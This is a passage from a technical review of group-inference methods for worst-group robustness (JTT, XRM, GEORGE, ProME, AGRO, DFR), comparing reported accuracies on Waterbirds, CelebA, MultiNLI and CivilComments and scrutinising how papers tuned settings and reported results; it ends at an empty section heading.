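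Garg and colleagues use the mistakes to build a classifier called a neural classification tree. It starts with one output per class. After each round of training, every output splits into an easy branch for the examples the network got right and a hard branch for those it got wrong, and these branches become the labels for the next round. A two-class bird classifier has four outputs after the first split. At test time, the highest output gives both a class and a branch, so the classifier predicts an example's group along with its class.

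On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch received 74% of the waterbirds on land. Simplicity bias was weaker on a digit dataset with most of the 8s removed. ERM already reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the first round classified many 8s correctly and sent them to the easy branch.

### XRM: twins that copy each other's mistakes

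XRM (cross-risk minimisation), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, raises the error rate on minority groups on purpose, so that fewer of their examples end up grouped with the majority. It trains two networks, called twins, in a way that makes them rely more and more on the spurious feature:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, one for each twin.
2. Update each twin to lower its loss on its own half, with both classes weighted equally.
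3. For each training example, take the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. Let p be the probability of the class that this twin considers most likely, and C the number of classes. With probability (p − 1/C) × C/(C − 1), replace the example's label with that class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.
5. Put an example in the minority environment if either twin's prediction differs from the example's original label, and in the majority environment otherwise.

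The twin's highest class probability, p, is at least 1/C when there are C classes, so the formula in step 3 rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The result is the probability of changing the label to the predicted class, which has no effect if the two already match. With two classes, the formula reduces to 2p − 1, so a twin with p = 0.5 never changes a label and one with p = 0.9 changes it with probability 0.8. With three classes, p = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25.

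Suppose twin A trains on a picture of a waterbird on land, and twin B, which does not train on it, predicts landbird with p = 0.9. The label will probably change to landbird, and A then learns from this picture to associate land with landbirds. A's predictions on B's half now depend more on the background, so they change more labels there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Step 3 recurs throughout training, so even mild confidence has an effect. If B keeps predicting landbird with p = 0.6, the label has a 20% chance of changing each time and an 89% chance of changing at least once in ten repetitions.

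Each training example is new to one of the twins, so a mistake by either one is enough in step 5. That step must compare the twins' predictions with the original labels, but the program in the paper's appendix overwrites those labels in step 3 and uses the altered ones instead. This would hide most of the minority examples, so an implementation should keep a copy of the originals.

XRM chooses settings such as the learning rate by picking the twins with the most changed labels at the end of training, ignoring runs that misclassify a whole class. This criterion needs no group annotations. On Waterbirds, the labels that changed were almost all in the two minority groups, and runs with more changes led to higher worst-group accuracy in the final classifier. Ablations showed that XRM needs both the held-out halves and the label changes.

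The final classifier trains with group DRO on each combination of label and inferred environment, which gives four groups for a two-class problem. In 2024, Pezeshki and colleagues published a comparison of these groups with human annotations and with class labels alone. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs. MetaShift and ImageNetBG are further image datasets.

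| Dataset | Class labels only | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| ColoredMNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |

XRM's eight-point lead over human labels comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, human labels average 80.1% and XRM 79.5%.

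The human labels for ColoredMNIST are also unusually weak. They record which of the two handcrafted training environments an image came from, not its colour. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both environments, so group DRO with these labels still favours colour. XRM found the images whose colour contradicts their label, which a classifier that uses colour always gets wrong. Annotating each image's colour would have produced the same groups.

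So the comparison shows that XRM can roughly match good annotations, but not that it beats them. This is still a strong result, because XRM's grouping stage takes only about as long as one ERM run. On Waterbirds, grouping took 10 minutes with XRM and 20 hours with Learning to Split, which divides the data using an adversarial game. However, XRM depends on the spurious feature being the easier one to learn.

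### GEORGE: clusters in a trained network

A network can also place two kinds of example in different regions of its feature space while predicting the same class for both. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which uses these regions as groups. GEORGE trains a network by ERM, reduces the activations of its last hidden layer to a few dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. It then trains a new classifier with group DRO on the clusters.

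This can work because a classifier's predictions depend only on its features. If two kinds of example had the same distribution of features, the classifier would do equally well on both, so a gap in accuracy implies that the distributions differ. A larger gap implies a clearer separation. For the same reason, GEORGE can cluster on the part of the activations perpendicular to the decision boundary, which Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component.

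Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which matter most here. GEORGE automatically chooses the number of clusters using a score of how well separated they are, then divides the clusters further to find small ones and discards divisions that look spurious.

Even so, the clusters that matched the minority groups consisted mostly of majority examples. On Waterbirds, every run found a cluster with at least 95% of the waterbirds on land, but the guaranteed precision was only 15%. At those minimums, the cluster would hold 53 waterbirds on land and about 300 other pictures. If a classifier got half of the 53 wrong and all the others right, the cluster's error rate would be only about 7%, so group DRO would give it little extra weight.

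The features used for clustering also affect worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, clustering features from the ERM network gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.4%. Features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection gave 86.0%, about the same as group DRO with the true groups (85.9%). On Waterbirds, the pretrained features worked less well than those from the ERM network. These results support the use of both kinds of representation as inputs to AGRO's grouper.

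### ProME: groups from the network in training

All the methods above except neural classification trees infer groups with one network and train another on them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that this creates an environment–representation mismatch, because the groups reflect the first network's features, while the second may learn different features and fail on different examples. Their method, also called ProME, infers the groups from the same network it then trains.

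ProME represents each class by a prototype, the average of its examples' feature vectors, rescaled to length one. The network predicts the class whose prototype is closer in angle. After a few epochs of ordinary training, ProME gives each example a margin:

margin = cos(features, prototype of its own class) − cos(features, prototype of the other class)

The half of the training set with the lowest margins becomes one environment, and the other half becomes the second. The same network then continues training with two penalties for differences between the environments, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the average loss across environments. The split stays fixed by default, but a variant called ProME-Refresh recomputes it as the features change.

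Wang and colleagues prove that this geometric margin is proportional to the classifier's logit, with the sign set by the label. For two classes, the loss falls as this signed logit rises, so splitting the examples by margin also splits them by loss, and the low-margin half has the highest losses.

They report that on Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label in 68% of pictures in the low-margin environment and 1% in the high-margin one. The accompanying plot uses test pictures, where such conflicts are common. These percentages can't apply to the training set, which has only 240 conflicting pictures out of 4,795. Even with a perfect ranking, 90% of the low-margin half would be pictures whose background matches their label. A median split avoids tiny groups, but it dilutes the minority much as GEORGE's clusters do.

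In a matched experiment on Waterbirds, ProME's final worst-group accuracy depended very little on where the groups came from. Before the last layer was refit, accuracy was 78.9% with groups inferred from the network being trained and 69.0% with groups from a separate, frozen network, so avoiding the mismatch between the two networks seemed to help at that stage. ProME then refits the last layer on validation data with known groups, which brought the scores to 90.3% and 90.6%. Removing the penalties altogether gave 90.7% after the same step.

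### What an adversary could add

An adversarial grouper can use any number of groups (AGRO's experiments used between 6 and 24), whereas JTT, XRM and ProME make a single two-way split. JTT gives the same weight to misclassified waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, although the classifier may fail on them for different reasons. XRM separates mistakes by label, but mistakes caused by two different spurious features within one class would still share a group.

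But extra groups can be found without an adversary. On a dataset of skin lesions, GEORGE often found two clusters among the benign images without a coloured patch. In one, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in the other. Extra groups are not always necessary, either. Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. With only two inferred environments, accuracy on the worst test style was 77.3%, compared with 77.7% using the true styles and 71.6% using random environments.

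Another possible advantage of AGRO is that its groups can overlap. Paranjape and colleagues chose soft assignment so that AGRO could represent spurious features that occur together, as when one online comment mentions two identities. A hard split can't assign such an example partly to several groups, but clustering can, and Sohoni and colleagues describe a version of group DRO that accepts cluster probabilities.

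Groups that change with the classifier fit the purpose of an adversarial game better than fixed groups do. JTT's error set contains only the first classifier's mistakes, so, like AGRO's single round, it misses any new failures of the final classifier. An adversary that keeps responding to the current classifier could find these failures.

The evidence so far suggests that changing the groups frequently can do harm. Just Train Twice (JTT) reports an experiment on Waterbirds that recomputed the error set from the second classifier's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and to 72.1% with updates every 20, but was 86.8% with updates every 30 and 88.6% with updates every 50. CVaR training, which chooses the highest-loss examples again at every step, sometimes upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's fixed set included nearly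 90% of them. An adversary would probably need to let the classifier train for a long time between changes, as AGRO does, though further rounds brought no gain in AGRO's experiments.

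## What “without group labels” means when settings are tuned

JTT needs a stopping point for its first classifier and a weight for the examples that classifier gets wrong, EIIL needs a reference model stopped at the right time, and AGRO needs a value for α and a number of groups. Researchers usually choose these settings by training many versions and keeping the one with the best score on a validation set. If that score is the lowest accuracy across known groups, the method has used annotations of the spurious attribute, even if its training did not.

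### Three levels of supervision

Papers describe three different conditions in much the same words. In the first, every training example has a group label, as group DRO requires. In the second, only the validation examples have group labels, and researchers use them to tune settings and decide when to stop training. In the third, researchers use group labels only for the final test. The subtitle of *Just Train Twice* (JTT) includes the phrase "without training group information". This is accurate, because JTT used group labels only for validation, but it is easy to misread as the third condition.

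The second condition covers two different uses of the labels, which Wang and colleagues separate in their comparison of methods. EIIL and JTT use annotated validation data only to choose among trained models, while ProME also fits its last layer to that data.

Papers sometimes disagree about whether a method needs group labels. Paranjape and colleagues list GEORGE, which clusters a trained network's features, among the methods that assume group labels on held-out data. Garg and colleagues list it among the methods that use no group labels, because it chooses its final model by accuracy on the worst-performing cluster it found.

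### What annotated validation data are worth

In 2024, Pezeshki and colleagues compared several methods with and without annotated validation data. LfF (learning from failure) trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | Yes | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
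| EIIL | No | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| JTT | No | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 |
| LfF | Yes | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| LfF | No | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

When settings are tuned without group labels, EIIL loses 14 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA, and JTT loses 16 and 33. EIIL then does worse than the ERM baseline in the same comparison, which reached 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA. These figures come from earlier papers, not new runs, so differences in training could account for part of the gaps.

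The large drop on CelebA is expected when settings are tuned on average accuracy. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so raising EIIL's accuracy on them from 41.7% to 77.8% adds only 0.3 points to the average. The version of EIIL that reached 77.8% had an average accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 95.7% for the other, so tuning on average accuracy would select the version that does worse on blond men. This tuning does less harm on Waterbirds because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, which gives birds in unusual places a lot of weight in the average even without background labels.

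Plain ERM may gain just as much from annotated validation data. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, list published ERM results of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with annotated validation data, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% without it. If these are right, ERM with annotated tuning matches JTT on Waterbirds and EIIL on CelebA. However, Pezeshki and colleagues list the same 72.6% and 47.2% as ERM results *with* annotated validation data. Their own ERM runs without annotation scored above 47.2% on CelebA, so Tsirigotis and colleagues seem more likely to be right.

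Some methods do well without annotation. XRM averaged 80.4% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The text of the XRM paper lists JTT as the runner-up among methods without annotation, with 58.9%, but the paper's table also includes BAM, which averaged 79.8%.

### Retraining the last layer instead

Pezeshki and colleagues argue that an annotated validation set defeats the purpose of inferring groups. Someone must already know the spurious attribute to annotate the set, and anyone who has these labels can use them to correct the classifier directly.

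Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, does this by retraining only the last layer. It takes a network trained by ERM, freezes everything below the last layer, and fits a new linear classifier to the frozen features of group-balanced held-out data. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the new layer h minimises

(1/G) Σ over g of L(h, g) + γ‖h‖²

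where G is the number of known groups, L(h, g) is the average loss on the validation examples in group g, and γ sets the penalty on large parameters. Every group counts equally, however small it is. This can work because a network that relies on the background may still have learned features of the bird, and the new layer only has to give those features more weight.

In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected, DFR averaged 83.8% worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The best method that used validation labels only for selection averaged 82.1%, while JTT averaged 79.0% and EIIL 76.3%. Once the ERM network exists, DFR takes almost no additional time because it retrains only one layer.

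Last-layer retraining can also hide differences between ways of inferring groups. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of ProME on Waterbirds, changing the source of the groups, the criterion for splitting them or the invariance penalty. Worst-group accuracy differed by up to 12.2 points before they refit the last layer and by 1.3 points afterwards. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3. If a method refits its last layer on annotated data, a high final score is therefore weak evidence that it inferred good groups.

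However, the labels must come from suitable examples. With ProME's features held fixed, fitting the last layer on group-balanced training data gave 73.8% on Waterbirds, while fitting it on validation data gave 92.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training set having only 56 waterbirds on land. Another possible reason is that the network had already fitted those 56 pictures, so their features no longer resembled the features of new pictures. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 examples, the difference was only 1.8 points.

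One argument for annotated validation is that a few labels take little time to collect once someone suspects an attribute. CelebA already has hair labels, so annotators looking for blond men need to check only the blond portraits. Men make up 5.7% of these, so finding 100 blond men would mean checking about 1,750 portraits, which would take about five hours at ten seconds each. PG-DRO matched group DRO on CelebA with 988 annotated images.

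The reply is convincing for attributes that someone suspects and is allowed to record, though Tsirigotis and colleagues point out that privacy can rule out sensitive annotations. Where annotation is allowed, the same five hours of labelling would also supply data for DFR, so the reply justifies using annotations but not an elaborate method for inferring groups. It also does not help with an attribute that nobody suspects. Gender labels, for example, cannot be used to tune a classifier against a failure unrelated to gender.

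Annotated validation data also have to contain the groups on which the classifier fails. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a shape-recognition task in which some combinations of shape and colour occurred only in the test set. When half the combinations were missing from training and validation, group DRO with full annotations averaged 46.0% accuracy across the groups, and ERM averaged 47.7%.

### Criteria that use no annotation

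Several papers replace the known groups with inferred ones when they choose a model. This can go wrong if the inferred groups are poor. Compare the background rule on the Waterbirds training set with a hypothetical classifier that is right for 94% of every known group. Their worst-group accuracies depend on how one splits the data:

| Inferred split | Background rule | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
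| Background matches label, or not | 0% | 94% |
| Two random halves | 95% | 94% |

The even classifier scores best under the first split, and the background rule scores best under the random split. The background rule also scores far higher under the random split than under the good split. So an inferred worst-group score can be used to compare classifiers if the split is good and stays fixed, but it should not be used to choose the split.

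**AGRO's own worst groups.** Paranjape and colleagues choose the model with the best combined performance on the worst α-fraction of AGRO's inferred groups. To check this method, they also chose models using a known group. AGRO's accuracy on that group stayed the same on MultiNLI (82.3%) and Waterbirds (96.2%), so its inferred groups seem adequate for choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the classifier). Some baselines did improve when the known group was used. GEORGE rose from 54.3% to 76.0% on MultiNLI, and EIIL rose from 78.8% to 97.0% on Waterbirds, slightly above AGRO.

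The check does not cover the choice of α or the number of groups, because changing either one changes the measure as well as the model. Suppose five groups of equal size have accuracies of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The worst fifth scores 60% and the worst two fifths score 65%, so raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 improves the score without changing the classifier. A grouper that spreads the errors evenly would also score well, as the random halves do above.

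Pezeshki and colleagues choose XRM's twin networks by counting how many labels they change. This count tracked worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it measures confident mistakes whatever their cause. In their ColoredMNIST training data, colour agrees with the label for 85% of images and shape for 75%. Twins that relied only on colour could therefore change at most 15% of the labels, while twins that relied only on shape could change 25%. Choosing by the count would then select the twins that had learned shape, whose mistakes don't help find the colour correlation. XRM avoids this in practice because networks learn colour more easily.

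Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM on a dataset from earlier work that has the same pooled training data, but in which colour, not shape, keeps its relationship to the label at test time. XRM followed by group DRO reached 71% when shape was the right feature and 57% when colour was, while ERM reached 37% and 85% respectively. The twins train on the same distribution in both cases, so one cannot tell from the number of flips which dataset is being used.

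XRM also infers groups for the validation examples, and these guide the tuning of the final classifier. The best test of them comes from ERM runs, where group labels can affect only the choice of model:

| Groups used to choose the ERM model | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Human labels | 55.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 60.8 |
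| XRM | 58.6 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 60.1 |

On average, XRM's groups recovered most of the small gain from human labels. On CivilComments, however, the model chosen with XRM's groups was 9.3 points worse than the one chosen with human labels, and also worse than the one chosen with class labels.

Garg and colleagues group the validation examples by the easy or hard branch that a neural classification tree predicts for them after the first split. Pseudo worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these branches. They use it to tune settings over 50 to 100 trials per dataset, pick checkpoints and decide how deep the tree should grow.

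Each branch belongs to one class, so its accuracy is the share of examples assigned to it that have that class. Known-group accuracy is the share of a known group that the classifier gets right, and the two can differ sharply. Suppose a tree sends all 1,387 blond men in CelebA to the easy "not blond" branch, along with 100,000 people who are not blond. The branch has an accuracy of 98.6%, while accuracy on blond men is zero.

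This blind spot did not dominate in the experiments. Garg and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the pseudo score and true worst-group accuracy during training was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin lesions, but only 0.43 on the digit dataset with few 8s, where simplicity bias is weaker. These correlations support using the score to choose a checkpoint within a run, but they do not show whether it ranks different settings correctly, which the tuning relies on. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the tree may stop growing too early if the pseudo score falls faster than the true one.

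**A separate biased classifier.** Tsirigotis and colleagues use a separate model to define the validation groups. They pretrain a network on images without labels, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on top. This classifier is too simple to fit every training example, so it should rely on the easiest cue. Each pair of true label and biased prediction defines a group. In Waterbirds, for example, if the classifier predicts "waterbird" for every bird on water and "landbird" for every bird on land, the four pairs match the known groups. Each candidate model's score is its average accuracy across the groups or, for tasks with few classes, its lowest group accuracy.

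If the biased classifier makes no mistakes, the mismatched pairs contain no examples and the score becomes class-balanced accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between the best validation score and test accuracy was 0.82 with their frozen network and 0.69 with a biased classifier trained end to end on the labels.

Because the classifier that defines the groups is separate, a candidate model's score can't rise through changes to the groups. However, Tsirigotis and colleagues also used the score to tune how long the biased classifier trained, so the groups varied across the search. If the biased classifier had learned to recognise the bird instead of the background, a model that relied on the background could receive a high score. Their method still reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group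 annotation.

### Conflicting accounts of how AGRO was tuned

In the main text of the AGRO paper, Paranjape and colleagues write that they assumed no group annotations on the validation set, either for tuning settings or for choosing checkpoints. In the appendix, they write "We tune α based on known worst-group accuracy on each dataset" in the descriptions of both group DRO and AGRO. Later in the appendix, they note that they selected models for the main results using the predicted groups "and not known worst group".

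The two appendix passages are compatible if "model selection" means only the choice of checkpoint. Paranjape and colleagues would then have set α with known groups and picked the checkpoint with inferred ones, which would still contradict the main text. Alternatively, the sentence about α may be a mistake. It cannot be true of every dataset, because the paper gives a tuned α of 0.4 for SST2, QQP and COCO, which have no known worst group. It also does not fit group DRO, for which the appendix elsewhere gives a fixed α of 0.2.

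For α, the question matters mainly on CelebA. The search started from a default of 0.2 and tried five values from 0.1 to 0.5. The final value was 0.4 on CelebA and 0.2 on MultiNLI, CivilComments and Waterbirds, so leaving α untuned would have given the same setting on those three. The number of groups changed from its starting value on all four datasets, and the appendix does not specify which score was used to choose it. The plots of how α and the number of groups affect MultiNLI results did use a known group.

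The released code could show which score the program uses to pick a checkpoint, but it may not record how the researchers chose α. The paper alone does not establish that AGRO's results on the four benchmarks were obtained without group annotations, and CelebA is the most doubtful case. This also affects the comparison with other methods, since the baselines in the main results were selected without known groups, and EIIL gained 18 points on Waterbirds when known groups were used for selection.

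## Measured accuracy on worst groups and under distribution shift

The first figures here are historical results for AGRO, which Paranjape and colleagues published in 2022. They fine-tuned pretrained transformers (DeBERTa-base for text, BEiT-large for images) on four datasets with known groups, and compared AGRO with ERM, group DRO and three methods that infer groups (JTT, GEORGE and EIIL). Group DRO used the annotation for the first group listed under each dataset below. On MultiNLI, CelebA and CivilComments, EIIL's groups are just the class labels, so only its Waterbirds score measures an adversarial search.

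The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Known group | ERM | Group DRO | Best rival with inferred groups | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Negation | 75.8 | 84.2 | 76.1 (class labels) | 82.3 |
| MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | 45.5 | 43.1 | 48.2 (JTT) | 51.8 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 90.2 | 97.7 | 96.2 (GEORGE) | 96.2 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 97.4 | 93.4 | 96.1 (JTT) | 96.1 |
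| CelebA | Blond men | 39.6 | 86.8 | 75.8 (JTT) | 69.2 |
| CelebA | Blond, with eyeglasses | 53.8 | 82.7 | 82.7 (JTT) | 82.5 |
| CelebA | Blond, with a big nose | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 (JTT) | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, "Black" identity | 58.3 | 71.7 | 88.7 (class labels) | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, LGBTQ identity | 53.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 (class labels) | 66.2 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, other religions | 53.1 | 82.1 | 84.4 (class labels) | 66.7 |

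Lexical overlap means that nearly every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, which can lead a model to predict entailment incorrectly. The paper names both MultiNLI groups after the correlation, but ERM's low scores suggest that the groups contain the examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

AGRO beats ERM on nine of the ten groups, whereas JTT does worse than ERM on six, GEORGE on four and EIIL on two. AGRO's overall accuracy stays within two points of ERM's on every dataset. But AGRO beats the best rival only on MultiNLI. It ties on Waterbirds and trails on the other six groups, by up to 18 points on CivilComments. Averaged over all ten groups, ERM scores 63.6%, EIIL (mostly class labels) 75.4%, AGRO 77.0% and group DRO 81.8%.

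Paranjape and colleagues describe AGRO's gain on blond men as 75%. This is a relative gain, as accuracy rose 29.6 percentage points, from 39.6% to 69.2%. Their average gain of 25.5% over ERM is also a mean of ten relative changes, and the average in percentage points is 13.4. The same gain in points is a larger relative gain for groups where ERM's accuracy is lower. A gain of about six points is 7% for waterbirds on land but 14% for lexical overlap.

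The CelebA and CivilComments groups also share a weakness as tests. All six belong to the rarer class, blond or toxic, so a classifier that predicts that class more often will improve on all of them. Class labels alone brought accuracy on the three CelebA groups to 55.5%, 78.8% and 82.1%, and AGRO added 13.7, 3.7 and 5.0 points. On CivilComments, group DRO's overall accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 92.9% for ERM, which suggests that it flagged many non-toxic comments as toxic. The standard CivilComments score would reflect such errors, because half of its 16 groups are non-toxic. AGRO's figures here cover only three toxic groups, so they are not comparable with standard worst-group accuracy.

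### Validation images instead of test images

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures appear to come from the validation sets. In one appendix table, Paranjape and colleagues give eleven accuracies on waterbirds on land to two decimals, and each corresponds to a whole number of birds out of 133, the size of that group in the validation set. The overall accuracies beside them all correspond to whole numbers out of 1,199, the size of the full validation set. The test set has 5,794 images, according to Garg and colleagues. However, one figure from another appendix table (81.03%, with an older network) does not fit the pattern. The six CelebA accuracies on blond men fit the 182 blond men in the validation set, but not the 180 in the test set.

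The Waterbirds comparison therefore rests on only 133 birds, of which ERM classified 120 correctly, AGRO 128 and group DRO 130. The standard error on ERM's score alone is about 2.6 percentage points. The same images were also used to choose the checkpoint, which tends to inflate every method's score.

Paranjape and colleagues describe their results as means over three random seeds. Some of these figures may be from single runs, though, because they correspond to whole numbers of correctly classified images, and a mean of three runs usually would not.

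### Several correlations at once

Group DRO protects the groups specified in training, but on MultiNLI it lowered accuracy on another group. When trained on the negation groups, it raised accuracy on negation by 8.4 points but scored 2.4 points below ERM on lexical overlap. AGRO was trained without either annotation and improved accuracy on negation by 6.5 points and on lexical overlap by 6.3. With RoBERTa, an older language model, group DRO also lowered accuracy on lexical overlap, from 45.3% to 40.1%, while AGRO raised it to 49.3%.

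Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, give a general proof that group DRO can do worse than ERM on a group it omits. Suppose there are two groups and group DRO sees only the first. ERM already has the lowest possible average loss, so any classifier that does better than ERM on the first group must do worse on the second. With more groups, there is always at least one whose omission means that either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

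On CelebA, the omitted groups gained accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not imply that every omitted group suffers. Group DRO with gender annotations improved accuracy on blond people with eyeglasses by 28.9 points and on those with big noses by 23.1. Paranjape and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since some blond men wear glasses. Better accuracy on the blond class as a whole would also produce these gains.

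MultiNLI is the best evidence that AGRO can handle several correlations at once, but it is only one dataset with two correlations, and accuracy on lexical overlap is still only 51.8%.

### What the adversary contributes

Paranjape and colleagues trained group DRO on several kinds of inferred groups to separate the adversary's effect from the effect of its initial clusters. The table shows accuracy on the first known group of each dataset.

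| Source of the groups | MultiNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.0 | 90.2 |
| Clusters of fine-tuned features | 74.1 | 63.9 |
| DOMINO clusters | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Adversarial grouper | 79.2 | 94.7 |
| Adversarial grouper with pretrained features | 80.6 | 96.2 |

Adding the adversary to DOMINO's clusters raises worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on MultiNLI and 17.3 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gain is large even for a group of 133 birds, at 23 more correct predictions. But with DOMINO's clusters alone, the classifier scored well below ERM on Waterbirds, so most of the gain only brings it back to ERM's level. The adversarial grouper without pretrained features beats ERM there by only 4.5 points, or six more correct predictions.

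The MultiNLI column probably comes from RoBERTa rather than DeBERTa, the model in the main results. The adversarial grouper's 79.2% and its overall accuracy almost exactly match the RoBERTa result in the appendix. This matters because a better-trained RoBERTa reaches 77.3% under plain ERM. Against this stronger baseline, DOMINO's clusters give no gain and the full method gives 3.3 points.

The ablation also lacks a control in which the network is trained only to imitate the DOMINO clusters. The DOMINO row uses the clusters directly, while the adversarial rows use a neural network that first learned to imitate them and then trained against the classifier. The control would show how much of the gain comes from the imitation, which may smooth the groups, and how much comes from the adversarial training. Without it, the ablation supports the grouping stage as a whole more than it supports the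 adversarial objective.

### Tests on other datasets

AGRO is meant for data whose spurious correlations nobody has described, where no known groups exist to score it on. Paranjape and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, where the original shortcuts might fail. For MultiNLI they used seven test sets:

| Test set | ERM | AGRO | Change in points | Relative change |
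|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input shortcuts | 80.27 | 81.52 | +1.25 | +1.6% |
| Logical inference | 88.45 | 89.24 | +0.79 | +0.9% |
| Stress tests | 76.75 | 76.29 | −0.46 | −0.6% |
| HANS | 74.58 | 73.12 | −1.46 | −2.0% |
| WaNLI | 60.82 | 63.12 | +2.30 | +3.8% |
| SNLI | 83.21 | 84.78 | +1.57 | +1.9% |
| ANLI | 30.17 | 34.92 | +4.75 | +15.7% |
| Average | | | +1.25 | +3.0% |

The 3.0% average gain in the paper is the mean of the last column. ANLI accounts for about three quarters of it, and without ANLI the average gain is 0.9%. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool language models. ANLI has three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%. AGRO moved the classifier from slightly below chance to slightly above it, which is weak evidence of better reasoning about the sentences.

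The drop on HANS is more informative. HANS tests whether a classifier infers entailment merely because two sentences share words or phrases. AGRO had improved accuracy on the lexical overlap group within MultiNLI by 6.3 points, but that gain did not carry over to HANS, whose sentences are built differently.

Paranjape and colleagues trained sentiment models on film reviews (SST2). AGRO gained 4.7 points on SemEval and lost 3.4 on Senti140, a collection of tweets. The average relative gain was 0.5%, but it would be negative without SemEval. GEORGE scored 89.1% on SemEval, slightly above AGRO's 88.6%.

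The remaining two tests were more favourable. AGRO raised the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise paraphrased questions from 38.1% to 41.8% on PAWS, where the paired questions share the same words in a different order. The classifier still got most pairs wrong. Using class labels as groups reached 43.7%, but it lost more than eight points on the original dataset, which AGRO did not. AGRO also raised the accuracy of a classifier for seven kinds of object from 89.9% to 91.3% on new photographs. Overall, AGRO does little harm to accuracy outside its training data and sometimes improves it slightly.

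The competing methods often scored below ERM in these tests, but some of those scores look like failed runs. EIIL reached only 66.4% on SST2 itself, compared with 92.9% for ERM. GEORGE's overall accuracy on MultiNLI was 58.4%, but rose to 85.4% when the researchers used a known group to choose the checkpoint. AGRO's lead over these baselines shows that it was easier to get working without annotation, but not necessarily that its groups were better.

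### How much the pretrained network matters

Changing the pretrained network can alter worst-group accuracy more than changing the method. For waterbirds on land, ERM reached 52.6% with ViT, an older image transformer, and 90.2% with BEiT, while AGRO's gain over ERM shrank from 26.3 points to 6.0. Better pretraining did not help on CelebA, where BEiT's 39.6% on blond men was about the same as the 41.1% a ResNet50 reached under ERM in 2019. Gender may still be an easy way to predict hair colour, even for a network with better features for birds.

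The training recipe matters as well. The appendix lists ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI under several settings:

| Pretrained model | Batch size | Epochs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32 | 3 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32 | 3 | 73.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32 | 15 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 128 | 15 | 77.3 |
| DeBERTa-base | 128 | 15 | 84.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 128 | 15 | 80.6 |

Raising the batch size from 32 to 128, which requires no groups, improved RoBERTa's score by 3.6 points. Applying the full AGRO method to the larger-batch model added slightly less.

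The DeBERTa-base entry of 84.8% for ERM conflicts with the main results, where ERM scores 75.8% with the same model and number of epochs. If 84.8% were right, plain ERM would beat both AGRO (82.3%) and group DRO (84.2%) on the negation group, and AGRO's best result would disappear. The lower figure is more plausible, because ERM reached only 78.0% even when Paranjape and colleagues chose its checkpoint by accuracy on this group. The 84.8% may be a copying mistake, since it is also group DRO's overall accuracy on MultiNLI in the main results. Rerunning the ERM baseline would take little compute and would show which figure is right.

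### Conflicting baselines in the tables of 2026

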